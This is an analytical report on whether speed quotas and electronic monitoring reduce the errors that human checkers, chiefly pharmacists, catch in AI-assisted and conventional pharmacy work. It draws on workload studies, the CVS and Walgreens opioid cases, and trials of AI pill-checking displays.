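# AI monitoring and quotas for the people who check AI's output: effects on the errors they catch

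## The arrangement and the question it raises

Many organisations let software do a piece of work and employ a person to check the result. A checker is anyone whose job includes approving, correcting or rejecting the output of an automated system or of another worker. Some checkers are human backstops, meaning nobody after them will stop an error before it does harm. In some of these workplaces, separate software records how fast checkers work and compares their speed with a target. The question is whether people catch fewer errors when their speed is monitored and compared with a target.

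Pharmacies receive electronic prescriptions from doctors, often in shorthand. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon Pharmacy that turns the shorthand into plain directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A technician accepts or edits the text, and a pharmacist verifies it. An error can kill the patient, for example when methotrexate is entered as a daily dose instead of a weekly one. Pharmacists may also check filled vials from photographs. In the experiment in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists compared each photograph with a reference image and accepted or rejected the fill. The photographs came from a mail-order pharmacy where a robot counts the pills, labels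 the vial, photographs the contents and puts the cap on. Most pharmacists still look at a physical bottle, according to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, but the industry is moving towards photographs.

Checkers may also work against a clock. The US Department of Justice (2024) described one in a complaint accusing the pharmacy chain CVS of filling unlawful opioid prescriptions. CVS's computers showed staff a "triage queue" of tasks. If a customer wanted a prescription within fifteen minutes, the entry turned yellow as the deadline approached and red once it had passed. The company allegedly graded pharmacists on the percentage of the queue they finished in the allotted time. It allegedly set task times by timing selected pharmacists, without assessing whether they did the work properly, and raised the number of prescriptions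 it expected per hour when the labour budget fell short. In Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ sues CVS, alleging it knowingly filled unlawful opioid prescriptions*, a CVS spokesperson called the suit "misguided" and said the company strongly disagreed with the allegations.

This workflow is a composite. The complaint concerns ordinary queue software with no AI output to check, and neither pharmacy study mentions a quota.

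### Time, monitoring and advice

A throughput quota is a required or expected number of items per hour or shift. It may be a written rule or work through scores and performance reviews, as it allegedly did at CVS. Electronic monitoring is software that records a worker's pace, activity or results and reports them to managers or another system. Workplaces usually use the two together, and the composite pharmacy combines both with AI output. If checking gets worse there, the cause could be too little time per item, the experience of being monitored, or reliance on the AI, and each of these can occur without the others.

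People who check AI output can run short of time even when nobody is monitoring them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Monitoring can change how people work even when they have time to spare. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a 2021 review, reports that monitored people tend to do better on easy tasks and worse on complex or creative ones, though some studies find no effect. For a pharmacist, comparing two pictures of a pill is easier than judging whether a dose makes sense for a patient who takes four other drugs, so monitoring might help with the first task and hurt the second. The effect also depends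 on what the software counts. If it counts finished items but not caught errors, checkers spend time on each rejection and get no credit for it.

As for AI advice, a checker with all afternoon and no supervisor may still accept a wrong recommendation because it came from the machine.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A workload cap, a limit on how many items a checker may handle in a period, gives checkers more time but doesn't address misplaced trust in the AI. Showing the AI's uncertainty more clearly might help with trust, but it wouldn't change the quota.

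### Counting the misses

Suppose a checker handles 10,000 items, of which 1% are wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong items and rejects 2% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, but a 1% error rate is plausible. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* reports dispensing error rates above 1% in some community and hospital pharmacies.

| | Checker rejects | Checker approves | Total |
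|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct items | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real errors that the checker approves, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker rejects, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. An escaped error is one that passes the checker and reaches the patient, customer or user, as all ten missed errors do if there is no later check.

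Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a checker catches errors. The checker in the table makes the right call on 97.9% of items, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right on 99% and miss every error. If a faster pace doubled the miss rate to 20%, ten more patients would get the wrong medicine, but accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Managers rarely have the full table, because nobody knows how many of the approved items were wrong. What they often have is a count of errors that somebody reported. Three very different pharmacies could each receive five reports:

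| | Wrong items | Share caught | Escaped errors | Share of escapes reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good checking | 100 | 90% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Few errors to catch | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Escapes go unnoticed | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Counting the errors that checkers catch has a similar problem, because the count can fall either when there are fewer errors or when checkers miss more of them. The main safety measure in the Amazon Pharmacy trial was the "near miss", an error that a pharmacist spotted and sent back before it reached the patient. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% after the new system went in. Pais and colleagues read this as an improvement, and they may well be right, since a better drafting tool should produce fewer mistakes. But suppose pharmacists had been catching 90 errors out of 100 and then caught 60. They could have been as sharp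 as before, with about 67 errors to find and about 7 escaping, or there could still have been 100 errors, with 40 escaping. To tell which happened, someone has to recheck a sample of approved items or use planted errors, which are known errors inserted into the work to measure or maintain a checker's attention.

### Why checkers miss things

The most familiar reason is the speed–accuracy trade-off. People make more mistakes when they hurry and fewer when they slow down, at least up to a point. Fatigue changes how they balance the two. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* (2019) reports that in the first half hour of a task people slow down after an error to avoid another, whereas in tasks lasting over an hour they try to keep up their speed at the expense of accuracy. In an experiment without a quota, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026)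 had 36 programmers check code from an AI agent. Some of the code contained silent defects, which the automated tests did not reveal, and the programmers missed 43 of 71. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent on repairs, so it overstates how much longer they spent checking. In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmer rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so checkers may not ask for more time when they need it.

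Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare events. It can set in even when the work is steady and unhurried, so extra seconds per item may not prevent it. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, another 2019 review, lists visual monitoring and target detection among the monotonous tasks that demand sustained attention, and checking pills involves much of both. Lester and colleagues list fatigue, mental overload and tedium as possible causes. A quota could make the decrement worse by leaving too little time for breaks. The Department of Justice alleges that CVS's staffing model set aside 5% of working time for personal needs, which is 39 minutes in a 13-hour shift.

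The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so a checker may miss a larger share of them. This need not leave patients worse off. If the 100 wrong items in the first table fell to 20, the miss rate would have to rise from 10% to above 50% before more errors escaped. But a checker's record with a poor system is weak evidence of how the same person would perform with a good one. The effect also makes experiments harder to interpret, because they tend to use far more errors than real work contains. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, 24 of every 100 vials were wrong.

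Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own judgment. A checker may adopt a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it (an error of omission). Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Errors of omission are harder to observe because nothing appears on the screen. In *When Silence Signals Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) argue that when AI screens prescriptions, pharmacists may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the order is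 correct. Their editorial presents no new data, but the concern is reasonable where most orders pass without an alert.

### The case that a faster pace does no harm

The arrangement could still be safe even if all of this is true. AI may save the checker enough time, and catch enough errors itself, that a higher quota doesn't let more errors through. The number that get through depends on how many errors there are and on the miss rate, and AI could plausibly lower both.

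There is good evidence for part of this. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists review 213 hospital prescriptions, so that each prescription got one review with AI help and one without. With AI, the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 and the miss rate fell from 45% to 2%, with no increase in false alarms. At these rates, a pharmacist could double the pace and still miss far less than before. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also did better with AI overall. A time limit had made their unaided estimates worse, and AI help partly offset this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding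 for themselves.

The prescription study is the most striking of these, but it did not test whether pharmacists catch errors that the AI misses, which is what a human check is meant to do. The AI flagged all 62 prescriptions that the expert panel had originally judged faulty, so it left none of those errors for the pharmacists to find on their own. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists might rely on the alerts and look too little at everything else.

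The proportion of prescriptions that are faulty also matters, because it affects how many alerts are genuine. About 29% of the sample was faulty, and about four in five alerts were genuine. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were faulty, about 35% of alerts would be genuine. By the same arithmetic, if 1% were faulty, about 9% of alerts would be genuine. A pharmacist who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert even if it is genuine.

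The employer's quota determines who gets the minute saved on each prescription. A pharmacist reviews about 26 prescriptions an hour at 2.33 minutes each without the AI, and about 54 at 1.12 minutes each with it. If the quota stays near 26, the pharmacist has a lot of slack, but raising it to 54 removes that slack. The study offers no evidence about what happens at 70.

### No direct test so far

A short search found no study that tests the whole arrangement, with software setting the quota, AI producing the work and researchers counting the misses. One may exist. The closest is the pathology experiment, in which Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half the images. Under the limit, experts relied more heavily on the AI and made larger errors, though they did not abandon correct judgments for wrong AI advice more often. But the experts had no hourly target, and no manager monitored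 them on a dashboard.

A full test would have to vary the time allowed, the monitoring and the AI advice separately. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one at conventional levels of statistical significance and power takes roughly 200 wrong items in each group. If 1% of items are wrong, that means 20,000 items per group, and more if only a few checkers share them. Researchers can use far fewer items by raising the error rate, as the pharmacy experiments did, but this removes the rarity that makes real checking hard.

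The evidence therefore has to come from separate studies of workload, monitoring and AI advice. Adding up their results is risky because the parts can interact. In the pathology experiment, for example, AI help made the time limit less damaging overall, but the time limit made the errors caused by bad AI advice larger.

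## Pharmacists' workload and the errors that reach patients

American pharmacy chains timed their pharmacists for years before AI began drafting prescription directions, so the evidence from their stores about workload and monitoring involves very little AI advice.

### What the chains counted

The New York Times' *How Chaos at Chain Pharmacies Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2020) reports that the largest chains tracked how long staff took to fill a prescription, how many phone calls they made to patients, how many vaccinations they gave and how many customers they signed up for 90-day supplies. According to company documents, CVS expected staff at some stores to persuade 65% of customers collecting a prescription to accept automatic refills, and 55% to switch from 30-day to 90-day supplies. Staff also had to phone dozens of patients a day from a computer-generated list, and CVS assessed them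 on how many they reached and how many agreed. CVS and Walgreens both tied bonuses to their metrics.

Phone calls made to meet a target take time that a pharmacist could spend checking prescriptions, even though the target isn't a quota for checking. Wesley Hickman, a former CVS pharmacist in North Carolina, told the newspaper that he once filled 552 prescriptions in a 13-hour shift as the only pharmacist on duty, an average of one every 85 seconds. He also gave injections, counselled patients and staffed the drive-through. CVS said it could not comment on a former employee's individual concerns.

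The Justice Department alleged in its complaint against CVS that the counts also affected pay and staffing. CVS compared the number of prescriptions each pharmacist filled with the number headquarters expected, a measure it called "script count to budget". Pharmacists who beat the expected number got better reviews and bigger bonuses. Those who left tasks in the queue at the end of the day risked a worse review or discipline. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on the same measure and partly on a profit figure that improved when stores used fewer hours of labour. If a store filled fewer prescriptions than expected, headquarters cut its staff hours, which left the remaining staff even busier.

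According to the complaint, CVS did not reward pharmacists for examining a suspicious prescription carefully. After 2012 it nominally stopped counting controlled drugs, such as opioids, towards the prescription target. But investigating a prescription for one of these drugs still took time away from the prescriptions that did count, so in the department's view the pressure to hurry remained. Customer surveys allegedly added to that pressure by asking whether customers were satisfied with the wait, since a pharmacist who delayed or refused a doubtful prescription could expect complaints.

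### What pharmacists told regulators and reporters

The New York Times found that pharmacists had complained to state boards and professional associations in at least two dozen states. "I am a danger to the public working for CVS," one wrote to the Texas board. A pharmacist in South Carolina said they went from two misfilled prescriptions in three years to ten or twelve a year after staffing changed, counting only those that somebody caught. In a Missouri state board survey of nearly 1,000 pharmacists, 60% agreed that they felt "pressured or intimidated" to meet standards or metrics that might interfere with safe care.

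The chains said they set staffing carefully and intended their metrics to improve care. CVS said it had halved the number of metrics over the previous 18 months. The chains called errors rare but declined to provide data on them. Their trade group said it was wrong to "assume cause-effect relationships" between errors and workload.

The trade group has a point, because the letters show what pharmacists believed caused their mistakes, and people with a grievance are more likely to write. Pharmacists also disagreed about the effect of workload. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, Galt, Fuji and colleagues (2019) analysed a 2008 survey sent to every licensed pharmacist in Nebraska, about a quarter of whom replied. Respondents blamed workload for most of the errors and near misses they described, but only 24% said their own workload harmed patient safety, and 44% said it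 did not.

According to the complaint against CVS, pharmacists skipped several specific checks. Before dispensing an opioid, a pharmacist can look up the patient in a state database that lists the controlled drugs the patient has obtained from any pharmacy. One supervisor admitted that most pharmacists were not doing this, and another linked the omission to the time limits. A pharmacist told the company's ethics line that they often skipped past computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations because they could barely keep up with the prescriptions waiting for approval. One district leader admitted that pharmacists ticked a box to record calls to prescribers that they had not made and had no time to make.

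These accounts suggest how a quota could raise the miss rate without making anyone less skilled. Pharmacists under pressure skip the checks that take longest and that nobody notices are missing. The false call records also show a limit of electronic monitoring, because software that counted recorded calls would have made the pharmacy look careful.

### The cases against CVS and Walgreens

The CVS case began in 2019, when Hillary Estright, a former CVS pharmacy manager, sued under the False Claims Act, according to the Justice Department. The act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The department took up the case in December 2024. It argued that metrics and thin staffing led pharmacists to approve opioid prescriptions with obvious warning signs, such as a patient collecting the same drug from several doctors. Approving such a prescription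 counts as a miss. The department also alleged that CVS rejected a mandatory checklist for certain high-risk opioids after estimating that it would cost $11 million in extra labour.

CVS disputed all of this, saying the suit was trying to impose a "shifting standard for pharmacy practice" (Insurance Journal, *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit*, 2024). It asked the judge to throw out most of the claims, arguing that the Justice Department had not adequately alleged that the company willfully put profits over safety (Koo, *CVS Asserts DOJ's Opioid Prescription Suit Lacks Facts*, 2025).

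Richer (2026), in *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, reported in October 2026 that CVS had settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. The company must add safeguards to ensure that its pharmacies dispense controlled drugs only when medically appropriate. CVS said it strongly disagreed with the claims and had trained its pharmacists properly.

The Justice Department also sued Walgreens over opioids in January 2025, alleging that the company "systematically pressured" pharmacists to fill prescriptions without taking the time to confirm that they were valid. Walgreens settled three months later for $300 million, plus $50 million if the company changes hands before its 2032 financial year, according to the department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*. For seven years, Walgreens must also verify that it has enough staff for pharmacists to meet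 their legal duties on controlled drugs. The department moved to dismiss its complaint. Walgreens said the deal closed all its opioid litigation with federal, state and local governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025).

Because both companies settled, no court decided whether metrics or low staffing made pharmacists approve prescriptions they should have rejected. The cases also concern opioid prescriptions. Checking one properly can mean phoning a doctor's office that has closed for the night, so the cases are weaker evidence about quicker checks.

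By the time of the lawsuit, Walgreens had already changed how it judged its staff. *Walgreens will stop judging its pharmacy staffers by how fast they work* (Kaplan, 2022) reported that the chain would drop speed as a performance measure to reduce burnout and errors. This is close to an experiment on the effect of quotas, because the quota changed while the work stayed much the same. A comparison of errors before and after the change would be valuable, but none appears to be public. It would also need independent rechecks of filled prescriptions, since staff who feel less pressure may report more of their mistakes. Some states have gone further than Walgreens and banned pharmacy quotas.

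### Formulas rather than AI

CVS's headquarters set each store's staff hours by multiplying a standard time for each task by the number of prescriptions it expected the store to fill. The Justice Department alleged that the standard times made too little allowance for how complicated or risky a prescription was, and that executives overrode the calculated hours when the labour budget was too small to cover them. The department doesn't describe the formula as AI, and the calculation it describes could be done in a spreadsheet.

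Software did more to control the pace of work within a shift. It ordered the tasks, displayed the deadlines, produced the scores and generated the lists of patients to call. Pharmacists told The New York Times that automated systems also sent many of the refill requests that doctors hadn't asked for. None of this requires machine learning. Most of these accounts concern the years before 2025. Chains may since have adopted AI to forecast demand or set targets, but the public record of these cases doesn't show that they have.

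Pharmacists did have to judge one kind of automated output, the alerts about drug interactions and other problems. The pharmacist has to decide whether to act on each alert, although an alert doesn't draft the prescription or recommend a decision as newer AI tools do.

### Drug interactions in 672 pharmacies

Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007) compared busier and quieter pharmacists more systematically in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*. They combined a survey of 672 community pharmacies in 18 American metropolitan areas with insurance claims for the first three months of 2003. About 81% of the pharmacies belonged to chains. The odds of dispensing drugs that could interact harmfully rose by 3% for each extra prescription per pharmacist-hour.

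Each extra prescription per pharmacist-hour raises the odds of a potential interaction by about 3%, and these increases compound. The average pharmacy filled 1,375 prescriptions a week with 1.2 pharmacists on duty, or about 14 per pharmacist-hour if it opened for 80 hours a week. Going from 14 to 20 would raise the odds by 19%, because 1.03 to the sixth power is 1.19. The true estimate may be slightly higher. The published confidence interval runs from 1.028 to 1.048, and its midpoint of about 1.038 would make the increase 25%. If 10 in every 1,000 prescriptions carried a potential interaction at the slower pace, about 12 would at the faster one.

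The pharmacist working at 20 prescriptions an hour also handles 43% more of them, so the number of potential interactions per hour rises by 70% to 80%. But the rate that matters to patients is the one per prescription, because they need the same medicines however fast pharmacists fill them.

An important strength of the study is that errors appear in the claims data even if nobody notices or reports them. Its main weakness is confounding, where a third factor affects both workload and errors. Busy pharmacies may serve sicker patients who take more drugs, and those patients would have more potential interactions even if the pharmacist worked slowly. This worry is more serious because Malone and colleagues also found higher odds of such interactions in pharmacies whose software gave detailed information about them. Better information is unlikely to make pharmacists more careless. Perhaps pharmacies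 with many high-risk patients bought better software, or perhaps pharmacists who had the details felt able to approve more combinations. If the software result doesn't show cause and effect, the workload result may not either.

A doctor may prescribe two interacting drugs on purpose and monitor the patient, so a potential interaction is not always a mistake. Malone and colleagues defined workload as prescriptions dispensed per pharmacist work hour, and their study did not address whether anyone came to harm. It also gives little guidance about extreme workloads such as Hickman's shift, which works out at 42 prescriptions an hour, three times the average estimated above.

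### A hospital in Houston

The thesis *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers July 2011 to June 2012, when 50 hospital pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders and the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Pharmacy Times, which identified the site as a large medical centre in Houston, reported that the error rate rose with workload, from 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders, to 8.44 for 201 to 400 orders and 11.11 for more than 400.

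The reported error rate per shift is four times as high on the busiest shifts as on the quietest, but the rates per shift don't fit the rate per order if a "shift" means one pharmacist's shift. A pharmacist who verifies 300 orders a shift would verify 30,000 in 100 shifts. At 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, that should produce about 1.5 errors instead of the reported 8.44.

The numbers fit if a "shift" means the whole department's shift. Three shifts a day make about 1,100 a year, and 92 errors in 1,100 shifts is 8.4 per 100. The thesis supports this reading, since it defines workload as the average number of orders per pharmacist on a shift. With 1,100 shifts a year, the department verified about 1,700 orders in an average shift, which is roughly what six pharmacists would verify at 300 each.

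More orders produce more errors per shift even if pharmacists check each one just as well, so the comparison has to use errors per order. The number of orders per shift depends on how many pharmacists were working. The table uses two assumptions about that staffing level and represents the three bands by 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist.

| Orders per pharmacist | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders, with six pharmacists on every shift | Errors per 100,000 orders, with only three on the quietest shifts |
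|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If every shift had six pharmacists, the error rate per order would rise by about 60% from the first band to the second and then dip slightly. If the quietest shifts had only three pharmacists, they would have the highest rate. The second assumption is plausible because hospitals often have fewer staff at night, and the night shift had the fewest errors. The thesis reports a significant association between workload and errors (p = 0.007), but the published rates don't show whether pharmacists checked each order less well when they were busy.

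The study's co-author Kevin Garey told Pharmacy Times that the main lesson was "how remarkably safe" order verification was overall. By the published rates, about 71 of the 92 errors reached a patient without causing harm, 19 were near misses and two caused harm. But these are only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to report. The drug most often involved was a pneumococcal vaccine that had been ordered twice, and a duplicate order shows clearly in the patient's record. A dose somewhat too high for an elderly patient's kidneys would be much harder to spot afterwards.

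### Two hospitals in Taiwan

The third study, *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite pattern for dispensing errors, at least overall. It followed the largest medical centres in northern and southern Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. Together the two hospitals averaged 394 pharmacists and 463,587 prescriptions a month. Each pharmacist handled about 52 prescriptions per working day without help from technicians, because Taiwan does not allow technicians to dispense.

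Each month, the researchers counted reported dispensing errors, meaning the wrong drug or the wrong amount, and the suggestions that pharmacists sent to doctors about problems with a prescription. Reported errors averaged 8 per 10,000 prescriptions, and suggestions averaged 30.

The rate of reported dispensing errors fell by 4% for each extra prescription per pharmacist per day. When Shao and colleagues split the data by period, they found a fall of about 3% in 2012–2015 and a rise of just under 1% in 2016–2018, with a confidence interval for the rise from almost zero to 1.7%. Six extra prescriptions a day, roughly the difference between the hospitals' workload at the start and end of the study, would correspond to 18% fewer reported errors in the earlier period and 5% more in the later one. The overall 4% fall is larger than even the earlier period's 3%, probably because the statistical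 model also let the association change over time, and it may mainly describe the early years.

Shao and colleagues call the overall result "deceptive". They think busy pharmacists reported fewer errors in the early years, when the reporting system was less convenient, and that better computer systems later fixed much of the problem. This is plausible. If each extra prescription really raised errors by about 1% throughout, the early results would require the share of errors reported to fall by 22%, for example from 50% to 39%, when pharmacists handled six more prescriptions a day.

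Nobody measured that share, though, and elsewhere the researchers describe under-reporting as a minor problem. Shao and colleagues also suggest that pharmacists may have concentrated on dispensing when they were busy and spent less time reviewing what doctors had prescribed. If so, dispensing errors really could have stayed level or fallen while other mistakes got through.

The second measure fits this account. In both periods, pharmacists sent doctors 2% to 3% fewer suggestions per prescription for each extra prescription a day. They also made fewer suggestions in response to computer alerts about allergies and drug interactions, although the fall was smaller in the later years. If the proportion of faulty prescriptions stayed the same, busier pharmacists were missing more of them, including some that the software had flagged.

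But the researchers' data on suggestions also came from a reporting system. The hospitals paid up to 100 Taiwanese dollars (about US$3) for each suggestion, yet a pharmacist in a hurry might still phone the doctor and skip the form. If under-reporting explains the result about dispensing errors, it may also have affected the result about suggestions.

### Errors that nobody notices or reports

A heavy workload can make staff less likely both to notice an error and to report it. Suppose a pharmacy makes 100 errors in a quiet month and staff report 50 of them. In a busy month it makes 120, but staff have time to find and report only 40. Judging by the reports, the pharmacy would seem to have become safer, even though it made more errors.

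Differences in error reporting can easily be larger than the effect of workload on errors. One of the Taiwanese hospitals recorded 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other recorded 1, although they used the same reporting system and had almost the same workload. A difference in safety alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large gap. In Nebraska, 51% of hospital pharmacists said they reported errors to outside programmes, compared with 24% of outpatient pharmacists, according to Galt and colleagues. Pharmacists whose managers gave them incentives to report errors were much more likely to do so.

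Inspectors can find far more errors than staff report. The Oklahoma pharmacy board reviewed 305 prescriptions at one CVS store and found 66 errors, or almost 22%, according to the Justice Department's complaint. In Houston, staff reported errors in about 0.005% of orders. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the Oklahoma store was bad enough that the board fined CVS. But even if the usual error rate in American pharmacies were a tiny fraction of that store's, a voluntary reporting system like Houston's could be missing most errors.

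The drug-interaction study is confounded, but its data did not depend on a busy pharmacist filling in a form. That is a reason to give it more weight than the two hospital studies when judging whether workload affects checking.

### California's first mandatory reports

California requires community pharmacies to report medication errors that occur on or after 1 September 2025. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* for January 2026 gives the first results. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that runs the reporting system for the state, received 9,653 reports by the end of December. About 94% described no harm and 6% described mild harm. Pharmacies classified six reports as deaths, but none of the written descriptions in those reports mentioned a death, and two of the events may have been entered twice.

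Compliance was far from complete. Of 6,712 active pharmacies, 5,361 had registered with the system and 2,536 had submitted a report. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026) for June gives a later figure of 8,911 reported events in the first three months of 2026. The board expects the number to keep rising as more pharmacies register, so the increase isn't evidence that pharmacies are getting worse.

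Many of the reported errors also happened after the pharmacist's check. Almost a quarter of all reported errors involved the wrong patient, and 60% of those occurred at the point of sale or delivery, often because staff handed someone another customer's bag. Perfect checking by the pharmacist wouldn't have prevented these errors. Workload could still have contributed, since a hurried assistant may forget to ask for a date of birth.

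The data are least helpful on workload. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *California Medication Error Reporting (CAMER)* (2025) lists what pharmacies must submit, but marks the day's volume of work and the level of staffing as optional because the person reporting may not know them. The institute's first analysis gives no figures for volume of work. Only 12.6% of reports included the level of staffing, which was described as regular in 83% of those reports and less than usual in 15.5%.

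The 15.5% figure doesn't show how much short staffing contributes to errors, because California doesn't collect the share of prescriptions that pharmacies fill while short of staff. If that share were 10%, the error rate would be higher at those times, and if it were 25%, the rate would be lower. "Regular" staffing may also be thin, as many chain pharmacists complained.

Sometimes only the written description indicates how busy a pharmacy was. In one case a patient should have received 2.5 mg tablets of the blood thinner Xarelto but got 20 mg tablets, and took 24 of them before anyone discovered the mistake. The patient's daughter remembered a busy afternoon and a frustrated clerk who couldn't find everything.

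To learn whether a faster pace causes more errors, the state would need the number of prescriptions filled and pharmacist-hours worked each day, including days without a reported error. It would also need inspectors to recheck a random sample of filled prescriptions at busy and quiet pharmacies, because the busy ones may report a smaller share of their errors.

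## Trials of AI advice to pharmacists checking pills

Researchers at the University of Michigan gave pharmacists AI advice and plenty of time, whereas the pharmacists in the workload studies were short of time and had little AI to rely on. The Michigan experiments provide evidence about reliance on AI, but only indirect evidence about quotas.

### The task and the two displays

Pharmacists compare a photograph of a filled vial with a reference image and accept or reject the vial. A vial that holds the wrong pill is misfilled.

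An AI model predicts which product is in the photograph, and software compares the prediction with the prescription. The plain display puts a green tick for a match or a red cross for a mismatch beside each of the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). Four ticks amount to advice to accept, and any cross to advice to reject.

The other display adds a histogram of the model's uncertainty, because pharmacists in earlier focus groups had asked to see the probabilities. The model examines each photograph 50 times, randomly switching off some of its internal connections each time, and every pass gives a probability for the predicted product. A tall green bar means the probabilities were consistently high, while a flat spread of colours means they weren't.

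### Errors caught and missed

Lester and colleagues ran the main trial in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists each made 100 checks with AI and 100 without, in random order. Half saw a plain AI display and half saw one that showed the AI's uncertainty. Each set of 100 contained 24 misfilled vials.

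The model normally identifies 98.46% of photographs correctly, but the researchers chose many that it got wrong, which lowered the figure to 79%. Of its 100 recommendations, 82 were correct, because in three cases the pill was the wrong one and the model misidentified it, but its advice to reject the pill was still correct.

The table gives the share of correct decisions in each situation. Pharmacists without AI checked different photographs and received no advice, so they have one figure for all misfilled vials and one for all correct vials.

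| Vial and AI advice | Vials per 100 | No AI | Plain marks | Marks with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Weighting the rows by number of vials gives miss rates of 18.8% without AI, 9.5% with the plain marks and 5.0% with uncertainty shown. Pharmacists missed far fewer misfills with the AI's advice, even though it was wrong almost a fifth of the time. The photographs could explain some of the improvement if the misfills in the unaided set happened to be harder to spot.

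The uncertainty display appears better than the plain one partly because pharmacists who used it rejected more pills of both kinds, right and wrong. They rejected 7.6% of correct pills, compared with 4.6% with the plain display and 5.4% without AI. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell right pills from wrong ones, separately from how readily they reject pills. It comes to about 2.5 without AI, 3.0 with the plain display and 3.1 with the uncertainty display. These figures suggest that AI advice helped pharmacists tell the pills apart, while adding the uncertainty histogram mostly made them more cautious. Lester and colleagues also suspect that the histogram worked by introducing doubt.

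### Two vials

The trial concluded that the uncertainty display is a safeguard against bad advice to approve a misfill. The evidence for this is very thin. It is the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% in the second row of the table, and each percentage is based on only 30 judgments, because 15 pharmacists used each display and each saw two such vials. Pharmacists were right 25 times with one display and 23 times with the other.

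If the displays were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least two judgments about three times in four. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 59% to 88% for the plain display and from 66% to 93% for the other. Both include the unaided figure of 81.2%, so the trial can't show that pharmacists did worse with bad approvals than with no advice. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the judgments as independent when everyone judged the same two vials.

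The explanation also has a problem. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, analysed trust ratings from the same 30 people. They note that when the AI approved a wrong drug, the histogram showed high certainty, so the display gave no warning in the two cases where a warning mattered most. Scattered histograms on other vials may have made pharmacists suspicious enough to catch these two anyway, but that kind of suspicion comes with extra false alarms.

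### Seconds per vial

Pharmacists decided faster with the uncertainty display than with the plain one in all four situations. When the AI correctly rejected a misfill, they took an average of 5.4 seconds with the uncertainty display and 6.3 with the plain one. They were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected a correct vial, taking 7.6 and 9.3 seconds respectively. Compared with having no AI, the uncertainty display saved time in every situation except that one, and the plain display saved time in none.

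Surprisingly, the group with more to read finished sooner, perhaps partly because its members were younger. They averaged 36 years old, compared with 43 in the plain-display group. Only one of them had worked for at least 21 years, compared with five of the 15 in the plain-display group. Random assignment often leaves differences like these when groups are so small.

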